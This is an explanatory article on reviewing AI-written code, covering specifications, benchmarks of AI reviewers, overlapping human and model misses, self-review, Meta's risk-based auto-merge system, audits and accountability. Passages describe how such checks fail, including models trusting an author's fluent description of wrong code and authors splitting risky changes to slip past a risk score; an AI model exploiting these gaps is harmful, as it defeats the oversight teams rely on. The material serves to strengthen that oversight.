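| StrongDM | Hidden scenarios, often with a model as judge | Mistakes that the judge also makes |
| Stannard's parser | Thousands of commands with expected results | Commands unlike those in the collection |
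| Bun | Tests from before the port, and the old program | Untested behaviour, and mistakes in the old program |

Bun's standard was the best of these because it existed before the agents started work, and years of use had already exposed its faults. Tests that an agent writes along with the code have no such history. If tests are to replace reading the code, a person has to read the tests, or at least every change to them.

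An older program can supply expected results that nobody has written down. If the shop is replacing an old orders page, its developers can run both versions on every pair of dates from the past year and look only at the differences. The missing orders of 31 March would show up at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually take a long time because people keep adding features to the old version. A port that takes 11 days largely avoids this, so the old program changes little before the two versions are compared.

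But comparing a new program with the old one doesn't catch mistakes they share. The Bun port copied an off-by-one error in a list position from the Zig code, and the smaller limit on file names then exposed users to it. Likewise, if the old orders page used the dispatch date and staff want the order date, the two pages will match even though both use the wrong date.

A formal proof covers every possible input, not just a set of examples. The developer writes a specification, which states in mathematical language what the code must do. A program called a proof checker then confirms that the code meets the specification. If the checker is sound, developers can rely on this result without reading the code, though someone still has to read the specification carefully.

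Sorting a list shows why. A natural specification is that the function must return a list in ascending order. This function meets it:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds even though the code sorts nothing. The table shows what happens to the list [3, 1, 3] as the specification gets stricter. Each row adds a requirement to those above it.

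| The result must | Wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| Be in ascending order | [] |
| Also have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also contain the same values, ignoring repeats | [1, 1, 3] |
| Also contain each value as many times as the input does | None, since only [1, 3, 3] passes |

Even the last version doesn't limit how long the function takes, and some proofs show only that the result is right if the function finishes. If the items are orders, it also doesn't determine which of two with the same date comes first. A user could be unhappy in each case even though the proof is valid.

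Teams that can't justify a full proof can get some of the benefit from property-based testing, which Stannard suggests as a simpler start. A tool generates thousands of random lists, runs the function on each and checks the same two rules: the result is in order, and each value appears as often as before. The reviewer again reads those two rules instead of the code. The tests don't cover every input, but they would expose the empty list almost immediately.

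Sorting is a favourable case because its rules take two sentences, while a fast sorting function can take dozens of lines. The orders page is less favourable because a full specification might be almost as long as the forty lines of code. It would have to define which date counts, when the last day ends, who may open the page and how cancelled orders are treated. It could still be worth writing, because the customer service staff know which date they meant and can check a plain-language version.

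## Can AI reviewers take over the reading?

Even if nobody writes a specification for the orders page, a team can have a model read the code. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewers already looked at more pull requests than people did. Whether they can replace people, and how far, depends mostly on the faults they miss, which are much harder to count than the ones they find.

### How an AI reviewer works

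Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a typical system that the company launched in March. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. They then check each suspected bug to filter out false alarms, rank the rest by severity, and post an overview and comments on specific lines.

On the orders page, one agent might flag a possible bug that drops orders from the last day, and another a possible crash when a date is blank. The agents then check the surrounding code and find that the framework already rejects blank dates, so only the comment about the last day reaches the developer. Anthropic's tool leaves approval to a person, but some systems also approve changes.

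AI reviewers mostly check code by reading more of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did while reviewing code. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. So a model would usually reason about what happens on 31 March rather than create an order for that afternoon and load the page. But running the code can reveal failures. Claude Opus 5, for example, ran a video downloader's new code on nine old livestream pages and found that it worked on only two.

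### Faults found and comments that are right

Two measures describe how good a reviewer is:

recall = real faults found / all real faults

precision = comments that are right / all comments

If a pull request has ten faults and the reviewer leaves eight comments, of which six identify different faults and two are wrong, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Low recall lets faults through, and low precision wastes the time of whoever checks the comments.

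Companies often report how many comments authors accept, because their tools record it automatically. The acceptance rate is a rough measure of precision, but it doesn't measure recall. In the example, authors might accept six of the eight comments whether the pull request had ten faults or sixty, but recall would be 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. The rate is only a rough measure of precision because an author may find it quicker to make a pointless change than to argue about it.

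To measure recall, someone needs a list of faults that doesn't come from the reviewer being tested.

### How many known bugs do they find?

Yang and colleagues built such a list from the history of 98 open-source projects. Their benchmark has 1,000 pull requests, each with one known bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later. The agents reviewed each pull request as it stood before the fix, without being told that it contained a bug. The table averages the results for the two halves.

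| Model | Bug in first comment | Bug in first five comments | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

The best score rose from 48% to 72% between February and July 2026, but much of the gain comes from writing more comments. Claude Opus 5 writes nearly three times as many as Opus 4.6, and if only the first comment counts, the score rises from 36% to 42%.

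The benchmark doesn't measure precision, so the other five or so comments could be valuable or worthless, and someone has to check them either way. If checking a comment takes three minutes, the team that reviews 60 pull requests a week would spend about 19 of its 40 hours on the AI's comments. This may be one reason the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed didn't find it easier to keep up when they used AI review.

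The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains a fifth of the gap. Models may also have seen some of the open-source code, and perhaps its later fixes, during training, which could explain another part of the gap.

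Agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. Some missed it because they believed what the author had written. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, the author explained in the description and a code comment what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. This is worrying when the author is an agent, because it will describe the intended behavior just as fluently when the code is wrong.

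Yang did the research at Microsoft, where his co-authors work, and the agents ran in Microsoft's Copilot software. Other evaluations are less favourable. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they detected only 15–31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. They did even worse when he gave them more of the surrounding code. The study dates from March, so it doesn't cover newer models. Models also got no credit for finding real bugs that the human reviewers had missed.

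An AI reviewer's score depends heavily on the test cases. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports results for five models on 150 samples, using the F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. A buyer should ask where a vendor's test cases came from.

### Comments that are right but unwanted

A reviewer's comment can be correct but not very useful. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 whole projects for bugs, a broader task than reviewing one change, and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. No agent found more than 21% of those bugs, and at most 8% of any agent's findings matched one of them.

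Yet most of the findings seem to have been real. A panel of models, which agreed with a human grader 93% of the time, judged 85% of them valid. The agents reported relatively more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some input it was meant to support. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid findings would still be unfixed after ten years.

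Some of those bugs may be serious and unnoticed. But if an AI reviewer raises six correct points and the team cares about only one, people may start skimming its comments, as they skim long pull requests.

### What Anthropic reports about its own tool

Anthropic said in March that it ran its review tool on nearly every pull request in the company, and that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The tool reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 findings each, and on 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

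These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells. The last one suggests high precision, though an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. None of the figures show recall, because the company doesn't say how many bugs got past the tool and turned up later.

It does give a good example of what such a tool can catch. A one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Someone deciding what to read by size alone would probably have skipped the change.

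A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. For the team with 60 pull requests a week, that is $900 to $1,500 a week. This is cheap if it prevents even one serious fault, but the bill will grow if agents multiply the number of pull requests.

### When a person and a model miss the same fault

Suppose a model misses 30% of faults and a person misses 40%. If both review every change, the share that escapes both is

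share the person misses × share of those that the model misses too.

If the misses are independent, the model misses 30% of the faults the person missed, so 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all faults escape. If the misses overlap fully, the person also misses every fault the model misses, so 30% escape and the person's review adds nothing to the model's.

Misses usually overlap to some extent because some faults are hard for anyone to see. Yang and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had let through, so it was 1.75 times as likely to miss a bug that people had missed. Applying that ratio to the assumed miss rates gives the middle row:

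| Overlap between their misses | Share of the person's misses that the model misses too | Faults that escape both |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 30% | 12% |
| As in Yang and colleagues' benchmark | 40% | 16% |
| Complete | 75% | 30% |

16% is much closer to independence than to complete overlap, so people and models still complement each other. Yang and colleagues also found that people were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. But the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the real overlap could be larger.

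Two models overlap much more in the bugs they find. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. The others found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it always missed. If they had found bugs at random within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. Adding more AI reviewers therefore won't reduce missed faults as quickly as multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

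### When a model reviews its own code

Overlap matters even more when one model both writes and reviews the code, because whatever caused a mistake may also stop the model from noticing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, such a reviewer checks the code only against the code itself. If the model that wrote the code read "orders up to 31 March" as ending at midnight, a reviewer from the same model family may read it the same way.

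The measurements only partly support that theoretical argument. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and could rewrite them but not run them. The counts below follow from the published results.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
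|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Itself | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | Itself | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own mistakes, so a model can catch errors it missed while writing. Claude fixed a few more of GPT-5.5's mistakes. Both models fixed the same number of Claude's mistakes, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the writer. Claude got the best result, 91.4% correct, both when writing alone and when reviewing itself, although its ten wrong solutions are too few to show much about what it overlooks.

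Contest problems also suit self-review unusually well because each comes with a full statement of what the program must do, which the reviewer can compare with the code. The orders page has no such statement unless somebody writes down which date the staff meant.

Using a reviewer model from a different company doesn't guarantee better code either. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) paired an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one on 12 real issues. In 40 completed runs, review never turned a failing solution into a passing one, or the reverse. But this is weak evidence, because for nine of the issues the models saw only the title, and the reviewer could not look beyond the changed lines.

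AI products often review code that they also wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that an AI product had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, though a product can use different models for the two tasks. People may also have reviewed many of these pull requests.

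In LeadDev's 2026 survey of 377 engineers and managers, 325 of whom finished it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents shouldn't check their own work.

AI review doesn't seem to have replaced people for most respondents, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. When people review code this way, the AI reviewer may be the only one that has gone through every line.

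### Why approving is harder than commenting

An AI reviewer that lists five suspected problems can be useful even if three are wrong, because a person decides what to do with them. If it approves changes by itself, it has to accept or reject each one, and a mistake either lets a faulty change through or blocks a good one.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on whether to accept or reject code. Each judged 1,090 wrong pieces of code and, for each one, a correct piece that the same author model had written for the same request. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model scored above 0.15 on a scale where 0 means rejecting correct and wrong code equally often and 1 means making no errors.

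Suppose 20 of a team's 100 changes are faulty. A strict AI reviewer with a score of 0.15 might reject 65% of the faulty changes and 50% of the sound ones, which would let 7 faulty changes through and send 40 sound ones back. A lenient AI reviewer might reject 20% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, which would let 16 faulty changes through. Neither could replace the team's human reviewers.

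The comparisons were deliberately hard and the reviewers had limited information, so the results don't show how often AI approval fails on routine work. They do suggest that a team should limit automatic approval to changes that are unlikely to do harm even if the reviewer is wrong.

### How Meta merges low-risk changes without a person

Meta has done this on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year, changes per developer rose 51% and the average change by a person roughly doubled in size. If both figures describe the same work, each developer produced about three times as many lines. Over 80% of the growth came from AI agents, and the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

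Meta's system, RADAR, sorts changes by risk in several steps:

1. It identifies who or what made the change. A fixed, rule-based edit that experts have already vetted can skip the later steps. A recurring task for an AI agent qualifies only after 60 days without causing an incident.
2. It sends some changes to people regardless of their apparent risk, such as open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
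3. A model trained to predict which changes will cause trouble gives each one a risk score. For people's changes, only the safest 5% pass by default. For trusted AI tasks, the safest 50% do.
4. A language model reads the code. It must classify every part as a safe type of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Changes that fail a step go to a person. Approved changes from agents merge after a delay, during which a person can stop them. A human author whose change passes can merge it and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

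RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Its changes were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. It also cut the median time in review by 35%. (The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in another measure, the time to close a change, which can't be literally true because no time can fall by more than 100%.)

The incident rate is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the AI reads code, because Meta selected these changes for their low risk. Adams and colleagues illustrate the effect of selection alone with the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes account for only 40% of the incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if nobody reviews either. A stricter threshold could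 widen the gap.

A fair test would take changes that had passed every step and send a random half to human reviewers anyway. If both halves had similar incident rates, human review wasn't preventing many incidents. Adams and colleagues didn't run this test. They mention that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, but the experts made that judgement in hindsight.

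### How a risk score can fail

A risk score is trained on records of problems that people noticed. The invoice page that shows Anna's purchases to Ben doesn't crash or slow anything down, so it might never appear in those records, and the score would then be unlikely to flag a similar page. If the team merges such pages without reading them and nobody complains, the records will make them look even safer.

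The score can also become outdated. If agents start making kinds of changes that people seldom made, past incidents are a poor guide to their risk. Once authors know that small changes pass more easily, they also have a reason to split a risky change into harmless-looking parts.

Random audits, in which reviewers closely read a sample of the changes merged unread, would expose some of these failures. The sample has to be random because auditing only the changes flagged as suspicious would miss the bad ones that the score failed to flag. A team could use similar audits to establish a model's record on one class of task.

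Suppose a team audits 300 unread changes and finds that six, or 2%, are faulty. With a sample of this size, the rate auditors would find across all unread changes could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the auditors also miss 40% of faulty changes, the best estimate of the true rate rises to 2% / 0.6 = 3.3%, or about 330 faulty changes in every 10,000 merged unread. The team can then decide whether to accept that rate or tighten the threshold.

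Audits are bad at finding rare disasters. If one unread change in 2,000 exposes customers' data, a sample of 300 has an 86% chance of including no such change. Fixed rules work better for these cases. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, would send every change to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote it. Under such a rule, a person would review the invoice page whatever its score.

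Adams and colleagues describe no random audits of the changes that RADAR merged without anyone reading them. One person could read about 300 of these changes in a week, which is little work for a company whose system has merged hundreds of thousands.

### Should a person still answer for every merge?

Some developers think people should stop inspecting each change, and *The End of Code Review* takes the same position. These developers can point out that people already approve much of the code without comment, that nobody can read everything at the present volume, and that the best AI reviewer improved greatly in five months. If a tired person skims a change for ten seconds after a model has spent ten minutes on it, her approval adds delay but hardly any safety.

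Yang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that only narrow changes with minor consequences are ready to merge without human involvement. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. Anthropic also leaves approval to people, even though it sells the AI reviewer. A model can't apologise to Anna, lose its job or be sued, so unless a person is answerable, nobody has much reason to make sure the checks work.

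An engineer could answer for a class of changes without reading every line, by setting the rules for it, checking the audits and stopping automatic merging when the results get worse. This seems better than asking her to click "approve" on changes she has no time to read. But it is fair only if the company gives her the time and authority to do those things, rather than just making her the person to blame when something goes wrong.

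Many companies haven't settled who is accountable for code that AI agents write and review. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named whoever approved it.

Gill says CodeRabbit releases most of its low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who merge risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their work until their record improves. Few companies could copy this yet, because only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production.
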